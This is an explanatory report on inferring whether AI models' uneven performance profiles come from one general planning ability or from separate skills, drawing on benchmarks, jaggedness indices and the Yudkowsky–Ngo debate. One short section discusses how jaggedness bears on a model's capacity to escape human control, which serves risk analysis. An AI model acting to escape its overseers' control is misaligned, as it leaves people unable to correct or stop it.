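# Inferring a general competence core from uneven performance profiles

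## Uneven performance and the question it raises

A capability profile is a system's scores across a set of tasks or domains. Current AI systems have profiles that look odd compared with a person's. The same model can do research mathematics but fail at household chores. There are two broad explanations. The model may have a single general ability to bring about chosen outcomes, but poor perception, missing knowledge or limited training hides it in some areas. Or it may have several narrow skills with little in common, and do badly wherever it lacks the right one. The scores alone are seldom enough to tell which explanation is right, and most of the difficulty is in working out what other evidence could settle it.

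OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, shows how widely a model's performance can vary across tasks. On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, using no random choices and taking time proportional to the network's size. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the main ideas came from Astra. Two days later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which tested nine language models on writing and running code to control a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times,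 then attempted ten new scenes per task, carrying over only its own notes and code. Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. It succeeded in every episode with the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt, but neither it nor any other model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Some of the models' failures at robot tasks may come from the robot's hands and control software rather than from the models themselves. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model did get a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. The same article describes an experiment by Robocurve with physical robot arms, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with new software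 that let it adjust speeds and send several commands without waiting. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likewise found that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints themselves but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose.

Difficulty controlling hands explains only part of Astra's weakness. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark described in Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, tests models on whole jobs with many steps, such as preparing a drink in a café. With a simulated robot body, nine models finished none of the 16 jobs. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera instead, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five and Astra finished one. Astra may have failed the other 15 because using grippers and a camera still requires a lot of difficult perception, or because it loses track of long physical jobs. The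 results don't distinguish between these explanations. Astra also has weaknesses that aren't physical. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble telling what the user wanted.

The hypothesis of a general steering core holds that a single component or process chooses actions to reach an outcome in many unlike domains. It requires a skill to be both present and shared, which are easy to confuse. A skill can be present but hidden, as when Astra can plan the laundry but lacks the motor control to do it. A skill is shared if the same internal machinery that found the spanning-tree algorithm also plans the laundry. If better control software let Astra load the washing machine, that would be good evidence that it could already plan the task, but no evidence about whether it plans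 chores and proofs with the same machinery.

### Measuring the unevenness

Researchers call an uneven profile jagged, a word that Dell'Acqua and colleagues brought into use in 2023 in work on how AI affects office workers' productivity. Hans Moravec had already observed such unevenness in 1988, when he pointed out that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation while perception, which people find effortless, took a great deal. The field lacked a numerical measure of jaggedness, and Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a jaggedness index in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026).

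The index compares a model with people, task by task. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of +1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person. Some models are so far beyond people at some tasks that one enormous z would swamp everything else, so Morris and colleagues clip the values at a limit, for instance 3, in both directions. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped values across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

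J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

If a model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task, J is zero.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for invited school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z-score of +1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02.

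| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual reasoning | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model improved on both tests, but far more on the puzzles (from 41% to 75%), so the distance shrank.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, but the figures no longer reflect the frontier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier Astra model, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the grid puzzles. Abstract puzzles are no longer an obvious low point, though laundry is.

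The example also shows how much the index depends on the human baseline. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have z-scores of about +2.50 and +1.57, because people's scores spread differently on the two. Its J would be about 0.47, so it would count as slightly jagged despite making no mistakes. The baselines also come from different groups, since the people who sit AIME are selected young mathematicians with strong ability, while the ARC-AGI-1 baseline is much broader. If the model were compared with ordinary adults, its mathematics peak would be higher.

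People are also better at some things than others, so Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people. Even that average is uneven in absolute terms, and a model with the same unevenness counts as smooth. Jaggedness therefore measures how far a profile departs from the human pattern. A smooth profile is not evidence of a single underlying ability, because a developer could in principle produce such a profile by training ten unrelated skills, each to the level of an average adult.

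The profile also depends on which tasks are chosen. Morris and colleagues consider listing tasks by cognitive ability, by practical skill, or by how people use models, and each list would give a different profile. The same problem arose with RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first because it did very well on tasks that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. If the benchmark had included a few more tasks requiring such movements, another model might have ranked first.

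All this describes performance but doesn't explain it. J may have fallen from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model reads grids more accurately, because its training included more puzzles of this kind, or because it reasons better in general. Each of these would lower the index in the same way.

### Competence and performance

Inferring the cause of a score requires separating what a system can do from what it shows on a particular test. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in the 1960s, calling a speaker's knowledge of the language competence and the use of that knowledge on a given occasion performance. For example, "The key the man the dog bit lost was brass" is grammatical, but most people who know the grammar still stumble over it because they run out of working memory. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines need the same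 distinction, because the two work under different constraints and a careless test may measure those constraints instead of the ability.

For language models, the distinction bears on a common form of argument that *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the robustness strategy. If a model has some ability, it should succeed on every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure on one of those tasks should make us less confident that it has the ability. This reasoning is sound when a task requires only that ability, but very few tasks do. *Deflating Deflationism* lists three other causes of failure that Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf identified in 2024. A task may make auxiliary demands, such as reading an image correctly. The model may have too little computation available, for example because it has no room to write out its intermediate steps.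 Or some other process inside the model may interfere with the right one.

The best-known case is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Earlier language models often got it wrong because of their input format, though many people took the error as proof that the models could not count to three. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into chunks and replaces each chunk with a number. "Strawberry" may become three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers and no letters. To answer correctly, it must have learned in training that the first chunk contains one r and the last contains two, which text seldom states. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure to a limit of perception.

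It matters what this explanation achieves. It shows that the wrong answer was poor evidence against the ability to count. It does not show that the model could count. Someone convinced that a general ability lies behind every failure can always name some auxiliary demand that might have got in the way, and the claim is worth little until someone removes the demand and looks again. (For the strawberry case that is easy: spell the word out with spaces, so that the tokeniser passes on each letter separately.)

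A model's score can change dramatically when it is tested in a different set-up. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small games without instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two set-ups, with no retraining in between. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, the software keeps the model's internal reasoning from one step to the next and condenses it when it grows long, and the best score was 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the score rose from 17.5% in the standard set-up to 98.0% in the other. Anyone who had seen only the 17.5% would have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at exploring and planning in unfamiliar surroundings.

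There is some merit to the objection that the two set-ups test different systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as a model plus a harness, the code that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tools and manages its memory. On that view, the better score belongs to a better agent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators report the tools, settings and computing budget along with the result. This seems right, because "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%" is incomplete without the harness. But if a harness merely preserves a model's own reasoning, the skill of working out a game has to come from the model.

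A high score can also overstate the ability it seems to measure. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodriguez Salgado, 2026) tested models on 110 pictures of mazes. GPT-5.4 solved 91% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, but the models typically converted the picture into a grid of text and then worked through the possible paths one after another. The result is some evidence of steering, since the models still chose moves to reach an exit, but very little evidence of visual planning. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a starker case, in which a network that classified skin lesions accurately relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, since doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often did. Mitchell is sceptical of inferring general ability from high scores. She observes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in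 people, but not in current AI. If she is right, this favours separate skills, though a bottleneck that affects only one of two similar tasks could produce the same pattern.

### Why the answer matters for AI risk

How reassuring a model's weaknesses are depends on which explanation is true. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may pose less danger of escaping human control, because it lacks the breadth to carry out a plan across many domains and needs people to fill the gaps. This is reasonable if the gaps are missing skills, since developers would have to train each skill in turn and outsiders would have some chance to notice the dangerous ones as they appeared. If instead a bottleneck is holding back a general ability, a single fix, such as better vision or lasting memory, could soon raise performance in many domains, including some that nobody had tested because the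 model was so plainly bad at them. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows that changing the software around a model can do this within one domain. Whether it could happen across many domains at once depends on whether the same ability underlies them all and on how many bottlenecks there are. A model with both poor vision and poor memory may gain little from fixing only one.

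## What a general steering core would be

Whether one ability underlies performance in many domains depends partly on what counts as one ability. People who argue about a "core" of intelligence use the word in at least three senses, and often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, such as the colour of the sky or the next word on a page. Steering is choosing actions to bring about a particular outcome, as in planning, design and getting round obstacles.

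Predictions have an objective standard, because anyone can check them against the facts. The scoring rule takes some care, though. Suppose the sky has an 80% chance of being blue. If forecasters earn whatever probability they gave to the thing that happened, an honest forecast of 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty earns 0.80. The rule rewards overconfidence. If they earn the logarithm of that probability instead, the average for announcing a probability p is

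0.8 × ln p + 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

which is highest at exactly p = 0.8, so honesty pays best. Two good predictors with the same information will therefore tend to agree, since they face the same facts and the same standard.

Steering has no such standard until someone fixes a destination. A pineapple pizza is a success for a person who wanted pineapple and a failure for a person who hates it. Two generals on opposite sides may be equally skilled and want opposite things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this a mathematical form in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, the agent acts as if it gave every outcome o a utility U(o) and picked the action a with the highest expected utility:

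EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The probabilities P are predictions, and the facts constrain them. The utilities U represent what the agent steers toward, which the theorem does not constrain. The words "as if" matter because the theorem concerns only choices, so an agent can satisfy it without storing a utility internally.

A steering core would be something like the ability to drive, without the choice of destination. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, one can teach people to drive without knowing where they want to go. In practice, the core would be hard to separate from prediction. Good predictions about physics require experiments, and a physicist who discovers halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. A test of scientific prediction may therefore measure a good deal of steering.

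### Three meanings of "core"

A functional core means that a system does the same kind of work in every domain. Whether it is proving a theorem or loading a washing machine, it chooses actions because of what they lead to. A mechanistic core means that the same internal machinery does this work in every domain. A statistical core means that scores in different domains share a common dimension, so systems that do well in one tend to do well in the others, as with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

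None of these kinds of core guarantees another. A phone might have both the chess engine Stockfish and a route planner. Both programs steer, since Stockfish picks moves that lead to checkmate and the route planner picks turns that lead to the airport. The phone therefore has a functional core, but it has no mechanistic core because the programs share no planning code. Phones with stronger chess programs also need not give better directions. Similarly, Stockfish and a human chess player steer the board towards the same end with no machinery in common. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, while the human considers a handful.

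Shared machinery can do different kinds of work. A person uses the same short-term memory to hold three chess moves in mind and to repeat a telephone number, but repeating a number is hardly steering. Shared machinery can also leave scores uncorrelated. Suppose a factory installs an identical planner in all its robots but pairs cameras and arms at random. Scores at sorting coloured beads will depend on the camera and scores at lifting crates on the arm, so neither score will predict the other, even though the robots use the same planner for both tasks. Scores can also correlate without any shared machinery. Rich companies may have both better weather-forecasting models and better chess programs than poor companies because they spend more on each.

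Yudkowsky and Soares use the functional sense. They compare intelligence to an engine, which is anything that turns another form of energy into motion. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all qualify, though they have very little in common inside. Their examples of intelligence also work in entirely different ways. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and Stockfish steers chessboards better than any human. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defines general intelligence similarly, as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics although evolution never selected them for it, which could be one mechanism or many.

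This definition is therefore not evidence of shared machinery. If engines that differ internally can all do the work, one system could contain several of them, perhaps one for proofs and another for chores. Yudkowsky thinks shared machinery is likely, but he argues for that separately.

### Yudkowsky's arguments for shared machinery

Yudkowsky made several of them in September 2021, in long written conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They were debating whether an AI could do valuable scientific work without also being able to take over the world, which depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Yudkowsky called the common element consequentialism. He used the word to mean steering, which is a search for actions whose results score highly by some measure, and not the moral theory.

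One argument starts from the human brain. People have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. Evolution selected their ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and dealing with one another, and Yudkowsky thinks people reuse the same reasoning to prove theorems. When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed the debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that creatures shaped by life on the savanna went to the Moon. He argued that the brain is large but "the coherence in it is simple", and that a simple pattern can carry over to situations only weakly like the ones that produced it. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, goes further and attributes the existence of general intelligence, rather than many unrelated special-purpose solutions, to a "relatively simple core structure".

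His other main argument is that a hard problem breaks down into many subproblems, and training is likely to find patterns that help with all of them. Yudkowsky expects many kinds of search to find these overlapping patterns before they find a separate solution to each subproblem. For example, he says nobody could train a system to be very good at driving red cars but leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the patterns required are nearly identical.

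The example is convincing because everyone can see that paint makes no difference to driving. The disputed claim is that proofs and laundry need the same machinery, and nobody can see that in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know what proving a theorem involves will underestimate the overlap. Ngo replied that people can also err in the opposite direction, because those who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears and their separate brain areas would be too ready to assume that anything that sees can also hear. Ignorance of the machinery can therefore distort the estimate in either direction, so it is no argument for a core.

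Another weakness of the argument about training is that brains and neural networks learn under different constraints. Ngo observed that children cannot inherit what their parents learned and must learn it afresh, which favours a brain that can learn almost anything. Yudkowsky accepted this. A neural network keeps what it learns in training, so it has more room for special-purpose patterns. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, worked largely by combining a huge number of shallow memorised patterns.

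Yudkowsky even conceded that a system of shallow patterns, with enough memory and a deep enough search, might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. So even on his view, a brilliant result in one domain does not show that the system has a core. GPT-6.2 Astra's spanning-tree algorithm is excellent evidence that the model can do difficult computer science, but by itself it is weak evidence about what in the model produced the algorithm.

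### General intelligence as all or nothing

A more radical position treats general intelligence as a threshold, so that a system either has the core or lacks it. Its defenders compare this to Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it could carry out any computation that any other computer can. A machine that falls just short of this cannot make up the difference by being faster. People seem to have a similar kind of universality. They combine old concepts into new ones and use each result as a single unit in further combinations, which lets the same brain think about particles, chess strategies and markets. A system without this ability has to rely on a stock of patterns, however large, that it cannot extend for itself.

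On this view, the ability is also inseparable from steering, because every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, which can be anything.

Defenders expect a new core to be powerful from the start, but they accept that it might be weak. It might have little computing power, and older habits might override it most of the time. This is sensible, but a system with a weak core would look from the outside much like one with many good patterns and no core, so researchers could not tell them apart by ordinary scores.

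The Turing analogy also has problems. Even very simple systems can be universal computers. Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a table of eight entries, is Turing-complete, but it is clearly not a mind. If equally simple systems could have generality, quite primitive neural networks might have had it decades ago, and the enormous differences between AI systems since then would have some other cause.

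Even if the threshold is real, the change need not be sudden. The series a + ar + ar² + … has the finite sum a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1, and grows without limit when r reaches 1. But the sum is already 2a at r = 0.5, 5a at r = 0.8 and 10a at r = 0.9, so it grows a great deal before the threshold. Defenders reply, perhaps rightly, that crossing the threshold still matters because a system that can build on its own concepts no longer needs the world to correct it at every step. Sceptics answer that AI development already has powerful feedback loops, such as AI helping researchers to build better AI, and see no clear reason why a new one should be far more powerful.

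A laptop and a row of Rule 110 cells can in principle compute the same things, but they are built quite differently. So even if the analogy held perfectly, it would support a functional core but leave open whether the same mechanism is used in every domain.

### Doubts about a core

Ngo expects a continuum. In a write-up of his views after the first conversations, he noted that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. He also rejected the sharp contrast between memorising patterns and understanding. He argued that to store more and more patterns, a system has to infer some parts of them from others and represent them more abstractly. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world.

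Yudkowsky replied that one could believe all this and still doubt that systems like GPT-3 would reach human-level ability, since earlier designs had also run into limits. In another conversation, he and Ngo discussed whether GPT-3 was evidence against Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for the view of Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of it, but he did not accept that a much larger version of the same design would match humans.

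Later achievements are sometimes less useful for settling this than they look. Ngo predicted that narrow methods would keep succeeding until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe. Its proof with AI in November 2026 is an extraordinary result, but both men's earlier statements allowed for it.

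Ngo's most interesting argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are very similar to ours, and the two lineages separated too recently for much redesign, so he doubts that humans acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He attributes most of the gap to many small adaptations that directed an existing general intelligence towards useful skills, and to a culture that lets those skills accumulate. This is evidence against the idea that anything with a core can easily apply it to any task, but it is compatible with shared machinery. If Ngo is right, chimpanzees already have a fair amount of that machinery but lack most of what would make it productive.

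Others also expect gradual progress. In the last of the published conversations, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a large effect on the world require reasoning about consequences, but expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to such reasoning. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), did not expect a sudden jump from stumbling upon a deep core of intelligence. One objection was that the ability to automate AI research would be such a core, since it would make many other abilities easier to get. Cotra answered that coding models were already automating small parts of the work and would take over more complex parts in turn. Cotra thought this could happen fast, but without a long quiet period followed by a sudden jump. Cotra also distinguished finding a new core from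 improving the "core(s)" already familiar, which leaves open that some shared machinery exists, and both Shah and Cotra were mainly disputing how it would arrive.

According to a much more sceptical theory of human agency, planning has no simple core even in people. On this theory, someone who orders a cake a week ahead is merely following a custom learned from others, not working out a path to a future pleasure. School-leavers likewise look at universities because that is the normal next step. People look like planners because, over thousands of years, cultures have kept the habits that happened to work. This theory rules out a steering core but not general intelligence altogether, because people could still have a general ability to learn.

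Yudkowsky gave Ngo a partial answer, which is that people often steer without noticing. A habit can guide someone to a destination they never picture. But if cultural selection produced the habit, much of the steering happened over generations, and the individual only copied the result. We can tell whether individuals steer or only copy by looking at situations for which their culture has no recipe. The Moon landing seems to support Yudkowsky, though the engineers did have recipes for many of its parts.

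Ngo's remaining complaint was that he could not tell what followed from Yudkowsky's concept of consequentialism, any more than he could from the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity. He asked for successful predictions that would show it was more than a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky offered some plain ones, such as that people who want money will look for ways round a rule that stops them making it. He also thought the request was misguided. He argued that people ask how we know the planets move in a way that calculus describes, rather than expecting calculus to be proved by the discovery of a planet.

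Ngo responded that the application of consequentialism to minds, unlike that of calculus to planets, is not clear enough to check. His argument seems stronger. The prediction that people pursue what they want would hold whatever the internal design of their steering system, so its success cannot show that one mechanism serves many domains.

The vagueness remained after that debate. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025 LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, called the generality of human intelligence an illusion, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". Even if LeCun is right about the limits of human ability, those limits don't show how many mechanisms lie behind it, because a mind could use the same machinery for everything it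 does and still be unable to do many things.

### The meaning adopted here

From here on, this report uses "general steering core" in the mechanistic sense, to mean that the same machinery inside a system does the steering in many unlike domains. Unlike domains are ones such as proofs and laundry, which differ by more than a detail like the colour of a car. The core need not have appeared suddenly, and specialised skills may do some of the steering alongside it.

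A general steering core need not sit in one place. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a cat's ability to catch mice is spread across its brain, because each failure adjusts many parts a little. Someone who inspected the neurons one by one would not find a planner. A process similarly spread through a neural network would still count as a core if the same parts did the steering across domains.

A core also depends on domain knowledge, perception of the situation and some means of action to produce any result.

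## How one core and several separate skills give the same profile

Since a core needs other ingredients to produce a result, a low score might be due to a weakness in any of them. Suppose a system's success rate in each domain is the product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

success = core × knowledge × perception

This example leaves out a fourth factor, the means of action, because three are enough to make the point. The core has a strength of 0.9 in every domain because it is the same component in each, while knowledge and perception vary.

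| Domain | Core | Knowledge | Perception | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.855 |
| Laboratory planning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Robot navigation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Another system has no core. Its developer trained three unrelated skills, which happen to succeed 85.5%, 54% and 20% of the time. An evaluator sees only the right-hand column, which is the same for both systems. Running more tests would estimate the success rates more precisely, but it wouldn't distinguish the systems, because their true rates are the same.

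Adding more domains doesn't help tell the two explanations apart either. The core explanation fits three scores with seven adjustable numbers, one for the core and two for each domain. A fourth domain adds one score and two adjustable numbers. The separate-skills explanation has one adjustable number per score, which is also enough to fit any profile.

The strength of the core is just as hard to infer from the profile. Halving the core to 0.45 and doubling the knowledge factor in every domain leaves the scores unchanged. Software, for example, is 0.45 × 1.9 × 1 = 0.855. A knowledge factor of 1.9 cannot be a probability, but it can be a rating on a scale with no maximum. If no factor can exceed 1, the core must be at least 0.855, because a weaker core could not reach the software score even with perfect knowledge and perception. A system's best score therefore sets a minimum for the strength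 of its core, but only if it has a core, and the system with three unrelated skills reaches 85.5% without one.

### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Multiplying the factors is also an assumption. It means that a perception factor of 0.25 limits success to 25%, however good the planning is. Researchers who study tests call such a task non-compensatory. In the extreme version, called the weakest-link model, the worst ability alone determines the result. In a compensatory task, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

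*Position* (2025), which argues that AI tests need a theory of capability, gives an example of a non-compensatory task. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills gets it right unless they slip, and someone who lacks either one can only guess.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, treat the two kinds of task as ends of one scale. Someone who forgets what they have to do later can often get by with careful planning, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned the movements. To model both, the researchers had two language models rate how much each of 19,535 test items demands of various capabilities, from 0 to 5, and merged the capabilities into eight. An agent's margin on a capability is

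m = c − D

where c is the logarithm of the agent's capability and D is the item's demand. A positive margin means the agent has more of the capability than the item needs. For an item that needs K capabilities, a formula known as a soft minimum combines the margins:

z = α − (1/τ) × ln[ (1/K) × Σ exp(−τm) ]

The probability of success is then 1/(1 + e^−z). The intercept α raises or lowers all the probabilities together, and the temperature τ controls how much weight the weakest margin gets. When τ is close to 0, the formula is a plain average, so strengths fully offset weaknesses. As τ grows, z approaches the smallest margin.

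Suppose an agent has a margin of +3 in planning and −3 in perception, and α is 0.

| τ | z | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −2.31 | 9% |
| 2 | −2.65 | 7% |
| Very large | −3 | 5% |

The choice of rule can change whether an evaluator infers a core. Suppose the evaluator knows that the perception margin is −3 and sees a success rate of 9%. If τ is 1, the agent is an excellent planner with poor perception. If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, an excellent planner would have succeeded half the time. The same 9% then implies a planning margin of about −1.6, so the agent is also a poor planner.

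How general a model looks also depends on the rule for combining its scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5, a leading model of that year, on ten abilities and averaged the results to get 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but in an average, high scores offset low ones.

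Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the score from almost the same figures. The ordinary mean was 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, was 0%. Even the 16% is generous, because Fourati replaced a score of zero with a tiny number, without which the geometric mean would also be zero. If memory storage alone rose to 30%, the ordinary mean would gain three points, while the geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

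Real systems may not follow one rule in every task, since a model can compensate for a weakness in one task and be strictly limited by it in another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting entire codebases into its context, the text it can work with at one time. This works for short jobs but fails when a job builds up days or weeks of material.

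Researchers can test which rule fits if they have enough models and items. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, did this for formal planning puzzles. They gave 1,040 questions of eight types to models from three families, with and without room for step-by-step reasoning, and compared statistical explanations of which questions each model got right. The best explanation used two abilities and multiplied their probabilities of success:

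P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ is the model's level on an ability, b is the question's difficulty on that ability, and σ converts the difference into a probability. A single planning ability fitted worse than two multiplied abilities, and two abilities that could compensate for each other did worst of the three after a penalty for complexity. The improvement was modest, with the share of unseen answers predicted correctly rising from 84.7% with one ability to 86.1% with two multiplied.

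Huang and colleagues interpret one statistical ability as judging which actions are possible now and what each would change, and the other as judging which situations one could ever reach. Larger models and longer reasoning helped a lot with immediate actions but hardly at all with reachability. This is some evidence against treating planning as a single ability, but it is not decisive, partly because the study left out the strongest commercial models. Both statistical abilities could also depend on one planner. Judging what is reachable means keeping track of a huge number of possible situations, so a model with an otherwise sound planner might do badly because it loses track of them.

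### Recovering abilities from simulated answers

Prunty and colleagues also checked whether their method could recover known abilities. They created 20 synthetic agents with chosen capabilities, simulated the agents' answers to the test items, and estimated the capabilities from the answers alone. They compared the estimates with the chosen values using the correlation r, which is 1 when the two line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

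The method recovered each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses at r = 0.92. When each agent had its own intercept, it recovered their overall level at only r = 0.12, because adding the same amount to all of an agent's capabilities and subtracting it from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. The halved core is an example of the same problem, since doubling a number adds a constant to its logarithm. When all 20 agents shared one intercept, r for the overall level rose to 0.98, because any general difference between two agents then had to come from their capabilities.

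The shared intercept works only if there are several agents and they actually share a scale. A single model's profile provides no reference point for estimating the strength of its core.

When strengths could fully compensate for weaknesses, the method did worst on the three capabilities that 99% or more of the items require, with r between 0.61 and 0.73. An ability that almost every item requires is hard to isolate because there are hardly any items without it for comparison. A general steering core would be hard to isolate for the same reason.

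Recovery of those three capabilities improved to between 0.83 and 0.92 with τ set to 1, and Prunty and colleagues adopted that value as the best compromise across all eight. But they chose it because it made abilities easier to estimate, and real tasks may combine abilities differently. They also used the same model to generate the answers and analyse them. As they acknowledge, the simulation shows that the method works if tasks combine abilities as the model assumes, but not whether real tasks do.

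When profiled, six real models from Google and OpenAI all appeared strong in language, factual memory and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. These estimates also depend on τ. A rule that lets strong abilities make up more for weak ones could explain the same answers differently.

### Hidden or absent, shared or separate

Even an evaluator who knew the right rule would have to ask whether the skill in a weak domain is hidden or absent, and whether it is shared with the strong domain or separate. These two questions give four possibilities for a model that is good at proofs and bad at laundry.

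| | Same machinery as for proofs | Separate machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry skill hidden | The proof planner can also plan laundry, but the robot's hands are too clumsy | A separate chore planner works well, but the robot's hands are too clumsy |
| Laundry skill absent | The proof planner could handle laundry, but training never connected it to household tasks | There is no chore planner, and the proof planner could not do the job |

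A skill can be absent even when most of its machinery exists. A good pianist who has never touched an organ can't yet play one, but already has many of the abilities it requires.

Better hands would raise the laundry score in both cells of the top row but neither cell of the bottom row. To find out which column is right, researchers need evidence that connects the two domains. They can train the model only on proofs and see whether its laundry planning improves (transfer), compare many models to see whether the two skills vary together once other factors are accounted for, or disable part of the network and see whether both skills get worse. These methods also have pitfalls. For example, damage to a model's ability to understand instructions would ruin its performance on both tasks even if its planning were intact.

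The same model can have some skills that its answers don't show and lack others. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to judge whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared it with the model's own verdict. On questions about what an action would change, the probe was right 88% of the time. In 45% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which suggests that the model often had the information but didn't use it in its answer. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, the probe was right only about 58% of the time, which looks more like an absent skill. Neither finding is conclusive, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

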